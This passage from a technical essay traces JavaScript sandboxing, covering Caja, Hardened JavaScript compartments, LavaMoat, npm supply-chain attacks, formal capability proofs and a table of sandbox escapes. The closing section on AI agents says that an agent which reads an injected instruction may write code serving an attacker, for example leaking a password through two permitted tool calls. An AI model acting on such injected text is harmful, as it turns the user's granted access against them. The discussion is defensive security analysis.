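Miller put the ES5 script at about 3 kilobytes compressed and said it added no overhead while the gadget ran. That figure covers only the language, not the virtual page that Caja built for the gadget. In Bruant's thread, Reid measured the code that Caja loaded in ES5 mode at 387 kilobytes, minified but not compressed, and estimated that 244 kilobytes of it were for building the virtual page. He said this code took longer to run than to download. Browsers ran frozen objects more slowly because browser makers had optimised for ordinary ones, and Caja's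 replacements for faulty built-in functions were also slow.

Caja's developers still disagreed about its speed in 2020. In *Caja performance recommendations*, Power (2020) asked whether one page could hold about twenty third-party components. Reid answered that Caja's preparation of the built-in objects significantly slowed JavaScript and that its HTML and CSS sandbox had to run a lot of code. Miller replied that the preparation had negligible overhead in both Caja and its successor. Neither gave measurements. Miller was talking only about the language, so even if he was right, a page with twenty components would still have had to run the sandbox code.

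### From Yahoo to the archive

MySpace and Yahoo both deployed early versions of Caja in 2008. Yahoo used it to protect applications written for OpenSocial, a common gadget programming interface that MySpace and Google's social network Orkut also supported. Willison (2008), in *Posts tagged caja*, quotes Ben Laurie, one of Caja's designers, as saying that the launch on My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail had suddenly given Caja 275 million users. Metablocks called this "partially true", since people would have to see an application before they used Caja. The figure is a better measure of Yahoo's audience than of Caja's use. OpenSocial (2008) reported that My Yahoo alone had more than 20 million monthly visitors in the United States.

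Metablocks also reported that its developers had needed several workarounds, including one for parsing data in XML, a common text format.

Google used Caja in Google Sites, its tool for building websites, and in Apps Script, which lets people write small programs that work with Google's office software. Awad recalls a successful demonstration in Google Wave, a tool for shared documents, two days before Google cancelled Wave. In the demonstration, documents contained running gadgets, which could also contain documents.

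Apps Script shows why Google stopped using Caja. It first ran user interfaces in two modes based on Caja, and in December 2014 Google added a third that put the interface in a sandboxed iframe. Gupta (2015), in *Google Apps Script*, told developers to use only the iframe mode because it was faster and could do more. Google's *Enum SandboxMode* adds that this mode imposes fewer restrictions on code, though it may not work in older browsers. The iframe mode became the default for new scripts in November 2015 and for all scripts in July 2016.

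Browsers had since added the `sandbox` attribute for iframes, which lets a page's author stop a gadget from redirecting the window. This closed the gap that Willison had noticed in 2008. In his reply to Power, Reid advised against Caja for new projects and called the sandboxed iframe "much more robust and efficient" for gadgets that don't interact closely with the page. Caja had an advantage only for gadgets that do, such as those that exchange live objects with the page or with each other.

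Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and ended all work on it, including security fixes. Google said in its notice that nobody had actively kept Caja up to date with web security research, and that its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. A system that imitates the browser needs constant maintenance because the browser keeps changing.

In its notice, Google suggested that users of Caja's HTML and CSS sanitisers move to Closure, another of its toolkits. Closure's sanitisers replace only the part of Caja that makes documents safe to display, and Google named no replacement in the notice for the part that ran untrusted scripts inside the page.

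Awad doesn't mention the vulnerabilities in his account. He says the work on Caja continued outside Google in Secure ECMAScript and Hardened JavaScript, with funding from Agoric, a company that uses them to run smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain). Miller had already recommended Agoric's version to Power as "strictly better" than Caja's, which he said was mostly stuck in the concepts of ES5.

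## Hardened JavaScript: confinement inside the standard language

Two of the attacks in Van Cutsem's lecture succeed even if the application has divided its log perfectly between Alice's module and Bob's. Bob's code leaves the log alone. The first attack takes one line:

```js
Array.prototype.push = () => {};
```

The log's list inherits `push` from the shared `Array.prototype`, so after Bob's line runs, Alice's messages vanish, and so does anything other modules add to a list with `push`. Programmers call this prototype poisoning.

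The second attack reads a file of passwords:

```js
import * as fs from "fs";
const stolen = fs.readFileSync("secrets.json", "utf8");
```

Node.js, the most common program for running JavaScript outside a browser, gives its file library, `fs`, to any module that imports it by name. Bob's module can import `fs` even though nobody passed it a reference to a file. In Miller's terms, this makes `fs` a magic name.

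Hardened JavaScript blocks both attacks. It grew out of Caja as Secure ECMAScript (SES), and the company Agoric renamed it around 2020. Most programmers use it through the SES shim, a library that adds its proposed language features to JavaScript engines that lack them.

Existing ways to isolate code don't suit modules that need to share objects. A web worker shares no memory with the page and can only exchange messages with it. An iframe has its own built-in objects, so an array created inside it fails the test `value instanceof Array` outside it. Scripts can also still tamper with those built-ins. The designers of Node's `vm` module did not intend it for untrusted code.

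### Lockdown, harden and Compartment

An application can use the three operations of Hardened JavaScript like this, with the log from earlier and the text of Bob's program in `bobSource`:

```js
import "ses";
lockdown();

const { reader, writer } = makeLog();

const bob = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ read: reader.read }),
  __options__: true
});
bob.evaluate(bobSource);
```

`lockdown` changes the realm, which is one set of built-in objects together with the code that uses it. It first repairs features that give programs too much access. Regular expressions lose the old `compile` method, and functions that compare text no longer reveal the computer's language settings. In V8, the engine in Chrome and Node, error objects stop exposing the calls that led to the error, although the console can still print them. `lockdown` then freezes the primordials, JavaScript's built-in objects.

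Bob's first attack now fails because `Array.prototype` is frozen. It throws an error instead of failing silently because code in a compartment always runs in strict mode.

`lockdown` has to run early, because code that ran before it could already have replaced a built-in object. The documentation of the shim, *SES*, therefore lists all earlier code in the realm as code the application must trust. It also recommends loading the shim as a separate script, because many applications use a bundler to combine their files into one, and an attacker who controlled the bundler could alter the shim.

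The log already relies on `harden`, which freezes everything reachable from an object, including the objects it inherits from. JavaScript's own `Object.freeze` freezes only the object itself. `harden` isn't needed against the two attacks above, but it protects objects an application gives to several modules.

A hardened object can still have state that changes, as the log does. A hardened `Map`, JavaScript's standard lookup table, still accepts new entries because they aren't properties. Two modules that share a hardened `Map` can use it to exchange messages or references.

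`Compartment` blocks the second attack. Code in a compartment has its own global object, which contains harmless built-ins such as `Array` and `JSON` and whatever the application lists under `globals`. (`__options__` is a temporary setting while the interface changes.) Bob's program gets only `read` from the application, so it has no `fetch`, the function for network requests, and no `fs`. If Bob's code is a module with imports, the compartment passes the name of each import to an import hook, a function that the application supplies. The application can keep Bob's module from accessing files by supplying a hook that doesn't return `fs`. Together, the hook and the list of globals serve the same purpose as the table that E's loader takes.

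All compartments in a realm share the same frozen primordials, so an array from one passes `instanceof Array` in another. The exceptions are `eval` and `Function`, which turn text into code. Each compartment has its own versions, which run code with that compartment's global object. Code could otherwise reach `Function` through the constructor that all functions inherit, so `lockdown` replaces that constructor with one that only throws errors. Caja had to guard this route at every property access.

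Unlike a Caja gadget, a program in a new compartment can't read the time or call `Math.random` unless the application allows it, which removes two ways for programs to signal each other.

According to the *SES* documentation, if the shim and the platform below it are correct, a program in a new compartment starts with access to only one changeable object, its own global object. It can't perform input or output or measure time. To run two programs that distrust each other, the application can give each its own compartment, or put both in one compartment and freeze its global object.

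### How the shim confines source text

An ordinary JavaScript engine has no compartments, so the shim has to build them from existing features. The difficult part is running Bob's text without letting it find the real global object, where names like `process` lead to powerful interfaces. In simplified form, the shim does this:

```js
function makeEvaluator() {
  with (this.terminator) {
    with (this.compartmentGlobal) {
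      with (this.evalOnce) {
        return function () {
          "use strict";
          return eval(arguments[0]);
        };
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`with (x)` makes the engine look for names among the properties of `x` before it searches outer scopes. Strict mode forbids `with`, as Caja did, so the shim uses it outside the strict function in which Bob's code runs.

Suppose Bob's program contains the line `process.exit()`, which would end the whole application:

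1. The engine looks for `process` in `evalOnce` and doesn't find it.
2. It looks in the compartment's global object, which doesn't have it either, because the application didn't grant it.
3. It reaches the terminator, a proxy that intercepts names found on the real global object and returns `undefined` for them. The search ends there.
4. The program tries to read `exit` from `undefined`, which throws an error.

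`evalOnce` solves a smaller problem, which is that code run by `eval` can see the surrounding scopes only if the name `eval` refers to the engine's original function. The innermost scope therefore supplies the original for one call and then removes it. If Bob's program calls `eval` itself, it gets the compartment's version.

Shadowing names can't stop `import("fs")`, because `import` is syntax, not a variable that the engine looks up. The shim therefore rejects code that appears to contain such an expression. For modules, a separate tool parses the source and turns import and export statements into ordinary code that works through the import hook. The shim's developers left the parser out because it would slow down every application that loaded the shim. This translation is the only part of Caja's rewriting that remains, and it doesn't change property accesses.

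Moddable, a company that makes software for small devices, built compartments directly into its XS engine. According to Moddable's *XS Compartment* (2022), each compartment has its own global object, top-level variables and module table. Because the engine resolves names, XS needs no nested `with` statements. Many of these devices have no web origins, so they can't rely on the browser's same-origin policy, and their makers use compartments as the main security boundary. According to the project's website, Hardened JavaScript, the shim and XS still differ in details, so code may need changes to run on both.

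### What a compartment leaves open

Like an object in an E vat, Bob's program can loop forever or use up the memory. In some engines it can also inspect the stack, the record of calls in progress, which may reveal the layout of files on the disk. The shim hides the stack in Chrome's and Firefox's engines but can't in JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine.

Most of the remaining risk comes from what the application grants. If it gives two compartments the same unfrozen object, they can communicate through it. Another danger is reentrancy, in which a guest's code runs in the middle of the host's function. The forwarder that gave Alice's module a budget of 1,000 characters would be open to this without its check for text. Alice's code could pass an object whose `length` is a getter, a function that runs whenever other code reads the property:

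1. The forwarder compares `length` with the budget. The getter returns 0, and the check passes.
2. The forwarder runs `left -= msg.length`. JavaScript first reads `left`, which is 1,000, and then calls the getter again.
3. This time, the getter writes a message of 1,000 characters through the same forwarder. The inner call succeeds and sets `left` to 0.
4. The getter returns 0, and the outer call stores 1,000 minus 0 in `left`.

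Alice's module has used its whole budget, yet the full amount is still available to it. `lockdown` and `Compartment` don't prevent this, because Alice's code uses only the writer it was granted. The *SES* documentation suggests that hosts handle guests' objects through promises, which postpone the work until no other function is running. Checking that the message is a string also works here, because strings have no getters.

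### Compatibility and speed

Freezing the primordials breaks libraries that add methods to them or replace them. Some libraries that never intend to change a built-in object break too, because of a rule in JavaScript that its designers now call the "override mistake":

```js
"use strict";
const base = Object.freeze({ label: "none" });
const item = Object.create(base);
item.label = "urgent";   // TypeError
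```

`item` is a new, unfrozen object that inherits from `base`. The assignment would create a property on `item` without changing `base`, but it fails because the inherited property is read-only. Almost every object inherits from `Object.prototype`, so freezing it can break code that assigns an object its own version of an inherited method.

The *SES* documentation says that most existing code runs unchanged and that nearly all exceptions come from the override mistake. A library's author can fix one by defining the property with `Object.defineProperties` instead of assigning it. The fix also helps people who don't use SES, because Node's option to freeze built-in objects causes the same failures. In February 2025, the committee that standardises JavaScript discussed a new way to protect objects without the override mistake, according to *summary of the february 2025 tc39 plenary* (2025)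 by Igalia, a company that works on browser engines.

Neither the SES documentation nor Miller and Reid's 2020 disagreement provides timings. The slowdown probably depends on the program. `lockdown` runs once, while the `with` scopes can slow each lookup of a global name. Hardened JavaScript doesn't need a membrane, so calls between compartments can be ordinary function calls, which makes it suitable for modules that call one another constantly.

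### LavaMoat: a compartment for every package

Few programmers will write a compartment by hand for each of the packages an application uses. A newsletter that Van Cutsem quotes estimates that the average npm package brings in 79 others. LavaMoat, a set of open-source tools, puts each package in its own compartment and uses a policy file to decide what each one gets. A developer creates the file with one command:

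```
npx lavamoat app.js --autopolicy
```

LavaMoat examines the code of every package and lists the authority it appears to need. In the lecture's example, an application uses a package called `some-package`, which uses `entropoetry`, which uses `bn.js`. One entry reads, with its parts reordered:

```json
"some-package>entropoetry": {
  "packages": { "some-package>entropoetry>bn.js": true },
  "globals": { "process.exitCode": "write", "console": true },
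  "builtin": { "zlib": true, "buffer.Buffer": true, "assert": true }
}
```

The key gives the chain of dependencies that leads to the package. `entropoetry` may import `bn.js`, print to the console and set the program's exit code. From Node's built-in modules, it may use the compression and assertion modules and one class for handling bytes. It can't open files or network connections.

In the log example, the policy gives Bob's module access only to `console`. When Bob's code tries to import `fs`, LavaMoat stops it with an error naming the package and the requested module. The prototype poisoning also fails. The lecture's other attacks still work unless the developer divides the log into facets, because LavaMoat does not change what the application passes to Bob's module.

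The generated policy describes what the code does, which may differ from what it should do. If a package is already malicious when the developer generates the policy, the policy will grant the access the malware uses. The policy is most useful when a package changes. If a new version of a date-formatting package needs `fs`, it fails under the old policy, and a developer who regenerates the policy can see the new line. A developer who accepts every change without reading it loses this protection.

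The grants are also coarse. A package with permission for `fs` gets the whole file library, much as Hardy's compiler got the whole directory. A package that makes network requests for the application can send the application's data elsewhere.

### The npm attacks of 2025 and 2026

GitHub, which runs npm, published 69% more advisories about malicious packages in 2025 than in 2024, according to a post on its security blog that Van Cutsem quotes. The best-known campaign was Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025. It stole credentials and used them to publish infected versions of its victims' packages.

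Shai-Hulud ran from an install script, a program that npm runs while installing a package. LavaMoat's compartments would not have stopped it, because the theft happened before the application started. LavaMoat has a separate tool, `allow-scripts`, that disables install scripts except for packages a developer has approved. It would have stopped the worm on machines that used it, unless the infected package had been approved.

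In the same month, attackers put malicious code into two very widely used packages, `debug` and `chalk`, which colours text in a terminal. When a web application loaded the infected versions, the code intercepted network requests and changed the destinations of cryptocurrency payments. LavaMoat's compartments suit this case well because a policy written before the attack would have given `chalk` no network functions. Even if `chalk` had replaced `fetch` on its own global object, the change would not have affected the rest of the page.

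In his 2026 lecture, Van Cutsem says that most attacks still target install scripts. As defences against those improve, he expects attackers to move to code that runs when an application imports a package. If he is right, compartments will matter more than they did against Shai-Hulud.

### MetaMask and Agoric

MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that runs as a browser extension, can spend its user's money, so one malicious package among its dependencies could empty an account. MetaMask uses LavaMoat to defend against this threat, and it runs Snaps, which are plugins from outside developers, on the SES shim.

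Agoric uses Hardened JavaScript for smart contracts. Strangers write these programs, which control other people's assets, so a contract should be able to reach only the assets passed to it. Removing the clock and `Math.random` also helps because many computers run the same contract and have to agree on the result, which they could not do if each read its own clock. According to the fork of the SES proposal (TC39's *frozen realms*), Agoric's framework runs on the shim in Node and increasingly on a version of XS.

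Both projects show that Hardened JavaScript can support commercial products. Their teams also help to develop it, so they can fix problems more easily than most companies could. Its security record, which includes flaws in the shim, has to be judged separately.

### Why the standard still lacks compartments

TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, moves each proposal through numbered stages. At Stage 1 the committee explores a problem, and by Stage 2 it expects to add a feature eventually. At Stage 2.7 it has approved the design in principle and wants tests. Browser makers are meant to implement the feature at Stage 3, and the feature becomes part of the language at Stage 4.

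The committee has two proposals for isolating code. A ShadowRealm has its own global object and its own set of built-in objects, like an iframe without a page. A compartment has its own global object but shares the frozen built-ins. ShadowRealm is further along in the standards process, but Hardened JavaScript depends on compartments.

ShadowRealm reached Stage 1 in 2017 and Stage 2 in 2018, according to Patiño and Paradis's *ShadowRealm*. It advanced to Stage 3 in July 2021, and Firefox added an implementation, off by default, in August 2022. Daniel Minor then argued for moving it back to Stage 2 in *ShadowRealm*, a presentation for Mozilla. He reported that the work to connect it to the browser had stalled, that there were too few tests, and that the change could have a large effect on the code for web pages. The proposal returned to Stage 2.

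Much of the delay came from deciding which browser functions should exist inside a ShadowRealm. According to Balter's *ShadowRealm*, a slide deck from Salesforce, which paid for some of the work, the feature was complete in V8 and waiting for that decision. The decision lies partly outside TC39, with the group that maintains the HTML standard. By February 2025 the proposal's champions, the members who present it to the committee, believed that they had settled all of TC39's own questions, but they still had to find out whether browser makers wanted to build the rest. A few months earlier, replying to Ms2ger's *Enable ShadowRealm* (2024), the WebKit developer Yusuke Suzuki had written that his team was "really conservative" about turning ShadowRealm on, given the "previous turmoil". In June 2026, TC39's *ECMAScript proposals* listed ShadowRealm at Stage 2.7.

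Chromium's notice *Intent to Prototype* describes ShadowRealm as a way to run trusted code and warns that it is not a sufficient security boundary against many threats, because both sides run in the same process and memory. The warning applies to compartments too, and the SES documentation recommends combining them with stronger boundaries such as separate processes. But an application with a thousand packages can't practically run each one in its own process, so the usual alternative to a compartment for those packages is no boundary.

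The Compartments proposal reached Stage 1 in 2020 and had not advanced by June 2026. Farias explains in *Compartments* that the champions wanted to keep powerful interfaces away from third-party code, and found that most of the work was in letting programs control how JavaScript loads modules. Other proposals were changing the same part of the language. The champions spent about two years on the design, then split it into five layers, with the `Compartment` class on top.

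Kris Kowal of Agoric, one of the champions, called the original SES proposal "very stale" in the forum thread *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*. He said that the team would first try to standardise the module loader, and later `lockdown` and `harden`. In a message titled *TC39 Compartments on Matrix*, he wrote that he was narrowing the Compartments proposal to reduce resistance in the committee. Work on that proposal in the public repository stopped in December 2022.

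The champions have since moved to smaller proposals. Endo, the open-source project that maintains the SES shim, published one of them, *new Global*. It would let a program create a global object with its own `eval` and `Function` while sharing the other built-ins, which is most of what the shim's `with` statements achieve. The champions' reasons for it include malicious packages and code from AI coding agents, which may use the same global names by accident. At its September 2025 meeting, TC39 (2025) set aside two hours for a related proposal by Kowal and a colleague.

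Neither was on TC39's list of Stage 2 proposals in June 2026, but two of the three proposals that `new Global` depends on were on it, one at Stage 2.7 and the other at Stage 3. Another Stage 3 proposal, by Miller and others, would stop code from attaching new private fields to objects that can no longer gain properties. Until the committee adopts the remaining pieces, browsers and Node can run compartments only through the shim.

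## What has been proved about these systems, and how they have failed

Most of the guarantees so far rest on informal arguments. Miller reasoned about diagrams of objects and references, and the designers of Joe-E and Caja argued that their languages followed his rules. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly wrote that they knew of no proof, starting from a precise definition of what each program does, that E or Joe-E confines code. Researchers had published such a proof in 2000 for the operating system EROS, the successor to KeyKOS. Maffeis and his colleagues gave one for a language based on Cajita, the core of Caja.

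### From capability safety to isolation

Their definitions treat each read or write of one property of one object in memory as an action. The authority of a piece of code is a set containing every action the code might take, and possibly others. One component can influence another if it may write a property that the other may read.

Suppose a page runs a weather gadget and then a bank gadget. The gadgets are isolated if the bank gadget never reads anything the weather gadget wrote, and neither performs an action the page has forbidden. A language is authority-safe if it obeys two rules whenever the weather gadget runs:

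- If the weather gadget writes nothing that the bank gadget may read, the bank gadget's authority stays the same.
- If it does write something of that kind, the bank gadget's authority may grow, but only within this limit:

```
bank's authority afterwards  ⊆  bank's authority before
                              ∪ weather's authority
                              ∪ actions on newly created objects
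```

Capability safety is a stricter property. The authority of a piece of code must be the combined authority of the references it holds, and similar rules must hold for each reference. From this definition, Maffeis and colleagues derive Miller's four ways to obtain a reference. Their general theorems then amount to this:

```
capability safety  ⇒  authority safety
authority safety + separate starting authority  ⇒  isolation
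```

The proof of the second line goes through the gadgets in order. At the start, no gadget may write anything that a later one may read. Running the first gadget therefore leaves the authority of the others unchanged, so the same condition holds for the next gadget, and so on to the last. The argument fails if the page gives two gadgets the same mutable object, and no language can fix that.

The remaining theorem is that the core of Cajita is capability-safe. It depends on several assumptions:

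- It concerns Cajita's design. Google had published no formal specification, so Maffeis and colleagues inferred the design from the code and simplified it.
- Caja's functions for reading and writing properties work correctly. For example, the read function must never return `eval`, the `Function` constructor or a built-in method that could hand over the global object.
- Gadgets run one after another. The model has no clicks or timers that would return control to an earlier gadget.
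- The underlying language is ES3, without the changes that ES5 had just made.
- The code is in Cajita. The proof leaves out the translation from Valija, the language meant for existing code.

The assumption about the read and write functions matters most, because they are the part of Caja that an attacker would try to exploit. The last omission is the least serious, since Cajita limits a gadget's authority even if the translation is faulty.

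Maffeis and colleagues also prove authority safety for a second subset of JavaScript that isn't an object-capability language. It keeps `this` and `with`, checks property names against a list of forbidden ones, and adds a different prefix to each gadget's variable names. Isolation therefore doesn't require object capabilities. But code in this subset can use global variables, so its authority depends on what is in memory when it runs, and a programmer can't determine it from the references the code holds.

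### Checking the code that guards the boundary

A page that hosts a gadget also has code of its own, which gives the gadget an interface to call. In 2011, Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, showed how easily such an interface can go wrong. Their example, slightly adapted, is another write-only log:

```js
const entries = [];
const api = {
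  push: (text) => { entries.push(text); },
  store: (i, text) => { entries[i] = text; }
};
```

Neither method returns the list, but in ordinary JavaScript a caller can still get it by passing the word "push" as the position and its own function as the text. The caller's function becomes the list's `push` method, and the next call to `api.push` runs it with the list as `this`.

To catch such mistakes, Taly and colleagues built a tool called ENCAP. It turns the interface's code into a set of facts about which variables may refer to which objects, adds rules for an attacker who may call any method with anything obtained so far, and works out everything that follows. They prove, for a subset of strict JavaScript with frozen built-in objects, that if the tool doesn't find that the attacker may hold a protected object, no sequence of calls can leak it. The tool sometimes reports leaks that can't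 happen, because it ignores the order of statements and lumps together all calls to the same function.

ENCAP analyzed the roughly 1,700 lines of the ADsafe library in about five and a half minutes and found that the library could leak `document`. ADsafe hid the real page elements in properties with a reserved name, and one method let guest code write to that name. Yahoo adopted the researchers' repair, a check on the name, and ENCAP found no leak in the repaired library. Also in 2011, *ADsafety* (Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues) checked ADsafe's source code with a type system and found several bugs. By then, ADsafe had been public for three years and security researchers had studied it closely.

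ENCAP did worse on Caja. Every method in Cajita's library passed its result through the same `freeze` function, and ENCAP reported many false leaks because it couldn't distinguish those results.

A clean result from ENCAP shows only that guests never get a direct reference to the protected object. They may still misuse the interface. Taly and colleagues checked a small currency in which each purse hides a function that lowers its balance. They found that guests can't reach this function, which is necessary but not sufficient to prevent anyone from creating money. Their subset of JavaScript also has no getters, so it excludes the trick Alice's module used to get around its character budget.

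### Proofs about wrappers

The theorem about Cajita limits authority by following references from object to object. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens objected in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (2016) that this limit is too loose for the wrappers that make object capabilities useful. Suppose a page gives an advertisement a wrapper that blocks access to anything above one page element. Anyone who only follows references has to conclude that the advertisement may reach the whole document, just as the auditor overestimated what Bob could reach through his caretaker.

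Devriese and colleagues begin instead with a rule about effects, such as "print only capital letters". A value is acceptable if using it never breaks the rule. A function is acceptable if, given acceptable arguments, it obeys the rule and returns an acceptable result. They prove that any code that starts with only acceptable values obeys the rule. For example, if untrusted code can print only through a function that capitalises text first, a programmer needs to check only that function to know that the code will never print a lower-case letter.

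A rule qualifies only if it allows untrusted code to do nothing, since nobody can force the code to act. It must also allow any two permitted steps in a row, since nobody can stop the code from taking one after the other. A rule can still set a limit of one message if the wrapper records in a variable that the message has been sent and the rule takes that variable into account.

These proofs concern particular programs, but a programmer would prefer to verify a caretaker once and then rely on it everywhere. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) make this possible for caretakers, membranes and sealer pairs. They call a value "low-integrity" if no code can extract a direct reference to private state from it. They prove that a read-only wrapper around a variable is low-integrity if the variable's contents are always low-integrity.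 The log's first `read` method failed this condition because it returned the log's own list.

The main theorem is called robust safety. A program can contain assertions, statements that its author expects always to be true, such as "this variable still contains 2". If verified code gives outside code only low-integrity values, the outside code cannot make any of the verified code's assertions false. The proof assistant Coq checked all the proofs.

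These proofs use a small language with threads, and a proof for JavaScript would have to deal with many more features. The specification for membranes guarantees that what comes out is safe to share, but not that an object gets the same wrapper each time, which real web pages need. Swasey and colleagues were still working on a version for Firefox's membranes, and they describe such proofs as often tedious.

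Other flaws appear only when an object calls back into a pattern that is still handling an earlier call, or when several calls run at once. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, used a model checker, which can find such flaws because it tries every possible sequence of events in a small model. He had to use a weaker definition of revocation for a membrane in a concurrent system than for one in a single-threaded system. He also assumed that objects influence each other only through messages, so his results, like the other proofs here, don't cover timing channels, through which code signals by varying how long it takes to run.

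### Calls into unknown code

Sometimes verified code has to call a stranger's code. Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, use the example of a shop that asks a buyer to pay:

```
buyer.pay(this.account, price)
```

The shop's programmer doesn't know what the buyer's `pay` code does, and it might call back into the shop before it returns. The code receives the shop's account so that it can pay money in, but withdrawals also need the account's key. The programmer wants to be sure that the balance is no lower after the call than before. This holds if the buyer can't get at the key when the call begins, and if the shop's module never gives keys to outside objects and never allows a withdrawal without one.

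This is harder to state as a precise rule. The rule can't require that nobody outside ever has the key, because the owner has to be able to spend the money. Drossopoulou and colleagues therefore limit it to the duration of a call. If no outside object that the current call can reach has the key, the balance will not fall until that call returns. They call this a scoped invariant.

The rule was tested on three versions of the account. In one, nobody can change the key once it is set, and in another, changing it requires the old key. Both obey the rule. The third breaks it because anyone can set a new key. Its withdrawal method is the same as in the other two and checks the key correctly, but an attacker can replace the key and then withdraw everything. A reviewer who read only that method would miss the flaw. The rule names no methods, so it applies to any module whose accounts have a balance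 and a key.

*Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) introduced this style of rule about a whole module, and *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (2022) added a way to prove such rules for modules that never call unknown code. Drossopoulou and colleagues remove that restriction. They prove that their method is sound, and Coq checked the proof for the shop. Their language is again a small one, similar to Joe-E, and they assume that outside code can use the module only through its public methods. The other proofs make comparable assumptions about the platform, and attackers have usually got in by breaking such assumptions.

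### How the sandboxes broke

| System and date | Cause | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADsafe, 2010 | Library functions returned the global object or a real page element | Guests never receive a host object | Corrected functions |
| FBJS, 2010 | Applications could change functions that all objects inherit | Shared built-ins are frozen | A change to the library's calls |
| ADsafe, 2011 | A method accepted a reserved property name | Guests never receive a host object | A check on the name |
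| Realms shim, 2019 | Objects from outside leaked into the sandbox | Guests never receive a host object | Patches |
| SES shim, 2023 | The check for dynamic imports missed one way of writing them | The shim recognises all dangerous syntax | A corrected check |
| SES shim, 2025 | Some variables of the page's own scripts were visible in compartments | The shim hides every outside name | A corrected scope |
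| vm2, 2026 | Several features of the engine led to host objects | Guests never receive a host object | Versions 3.10.3 to 3.11.2 |

Maffeis and colleagues found the flaws in the table's first two rows while trying to write down what authority ADsafe and FBJS gave to guest code. One of the ADsafe flaws, which doesn't fit the categories, was in a function that checked the name of the element a guest wanted to create and then read the name again to use it. The guest could supply an object that returned a different name the second time. The same weakness let Alice's module overspend its budget. In FBJS, the flaw was an unfrozen built-in. Two Facebook applications could pass messages by attaching them to a function both inherited, and a hostile application could use the same flaw to take over the page.

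Caja is missing from the table because Google's notice of 2021 doesn't describe the vulnerabilities that people had reported.

In August 2019, the design-tool company Figma began running outside developers' plugins in the Realms shim, a forerunner of the SES shim. Within months, researchers reported ways to escape the sandbox. Agoric patched the shim, but Figma moved its plugins to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, which it compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a low-level code format that browsers run in a separate block of memory, so plugins no longer share any objects with the page.

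Both flaws in the SES shim arose because it works outside the JavaScript engine, where confining source text is difficult. The shim searches the text for dynamic imports without parsing it, and in 2023 its maintainers learned that the search missed imports in one position. A guest with no grants could therefore load modules with the host's authority. The 2025 flaw was in the terminator, which hid only names found on the real global object. Variables that a page's script declares at the top level with `let`, `const` or `class` are not properties of that object, so guests could see them.

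vm2 has the longest record. It runs untrusted code in Node's `vm` module and puts proxies between guest and host, much like a membrane. Its maintainer gave up the project in July 2023 after a series of escapes and advised users to move to a library that gives each guest its own heap. Releases later resumed, and so did the escapes. In January 2026, Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* (2026) described a way round the library's checks on promises, and told users to install version 3.10.2. BeyondMachines' *Critical Sandbox Escape in vm2 Library Allows Remote Code Execution* gives 3.10.3 as the version that fixes it, so users may have installed an update that left them exposed.

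More reports followed on 4 May 2026. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw that let guest code use a WebAssembly feature to obtain the host's `process` object and run commands on the machine. The report's title limits the flaw to Node 25, but the security company Socket also found it on Node 24 and in every vm2 release since 0.2.2, according to a summary on daily.dev. Version 3.10.5 of vm2 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) describes an escape through `SuppressedError`, a recent addition to JavaScript's built-in errors, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Version 3.11.0 fixed this flaw and the one in Averlon's *CVE-2026-24118*, which let guests reach host objects through an old method for inspecting getters. When VPN Central published *Critical vm2 flaws let attackers escape Node.js sandboxes and run host commands*, the recommended version was already 3.11.2.

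In each of these vm2 flaws, guest code reached something on the host's side by a different route. A JavaScript engine has many ways to give a program an object that bypasses the proxies, and each new language feature may add another.

### Is a shared heap too fragile?

One view is that a guest should never share a heap, the memory that holds a program's objects, with its host. In ordinary JavaScript, a guest can use a single leaked host object, even an empty list, to reach the host's `Function` constructor and gain all the host's authority. The host's developers have to close every such route, because an attacker needs only one. Figma acted on this view, and both BeyondMachines and VPN Central tell vm2's users to put stronger isolation around untrusted code.

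The other view is that a small set of frozen objects is sound enough when backed by a process boundary, as the SES documentation recommends. vm2's record is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. vm2 and the Realms shim gave guests their own built-in objects but left the host's unfrozen in the same process. In Hardened JavaScript, guest and host share one frozen set, and `lockdown` blocks the route from a constructor to `Function`. If a list leaks, the guest therefore gets only that list, though a leaked file library would still be a disaster. The two SES flaws were in workarounds that an engine with built-in compartments, like Moddable's XS, doesn't need.

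The SES shim has fewer known escapes than vm2, but that may partly reflect how many people have looked for them. None of the proofs covers the shim. Taly and colleagues wrote a script that prepares a browser for their subset of JavaScript, but they had no proof that it was correct.

A separate heap has drawbacks too. QuickJS runs code more slowly than a browser's own engine, and someone has to write a bridge for every host function the guest may call. That bridge can contain the same mistakes as any other interface. If the shop's module lets anyone replace the account's key, the buyer can empty the account even from another process. Miller's *Remaining Hazards and Mitigating Patterns for Secure Mashups in EcmaScript 5* makes a similar point about SES. It lists hazards that remain after SES has confined the guest and protected the built-in objects, and compares learning to avoid them with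 learning to avoid `goto`.

Whether a shared heap is enough depends largely on who writes the guest code. vm2's history is a strong reason not to rely on a shared heap alone when running programs from anonymous strangers, who can study the sandbox and try again as often as they like. Separate heaps are impractical for an application's own packages, and a compartment would have stopped the malicious code in `chalk` even if a determined attacker could have found a way out.

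## Agents that write code in a capability-safe language

An AI agent can also write the guest code, and it is hard to classify as an honest or malicious author. It normally writes code meant to do what the user asked, as the author of an honest package would, but after reading an injected instruction it may write whatever an attacker wants.

Most agents make one tool call at a time. In some newer systems, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and the host runs it, usually to reduce how much text the model must process. Carey explains in *Code Mode*, written for the web company Cloudflare, that every tool added to an agent takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

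When an agent writes a program, the host can also check it. An agent that may read files and contact the internet can leak a password in two permitted calls, as a module could with the confidential and public logs, and a sandbox wouldn't stop it. If both calls are in one program, a compiler can track the password from the file to the network.

### TACIT

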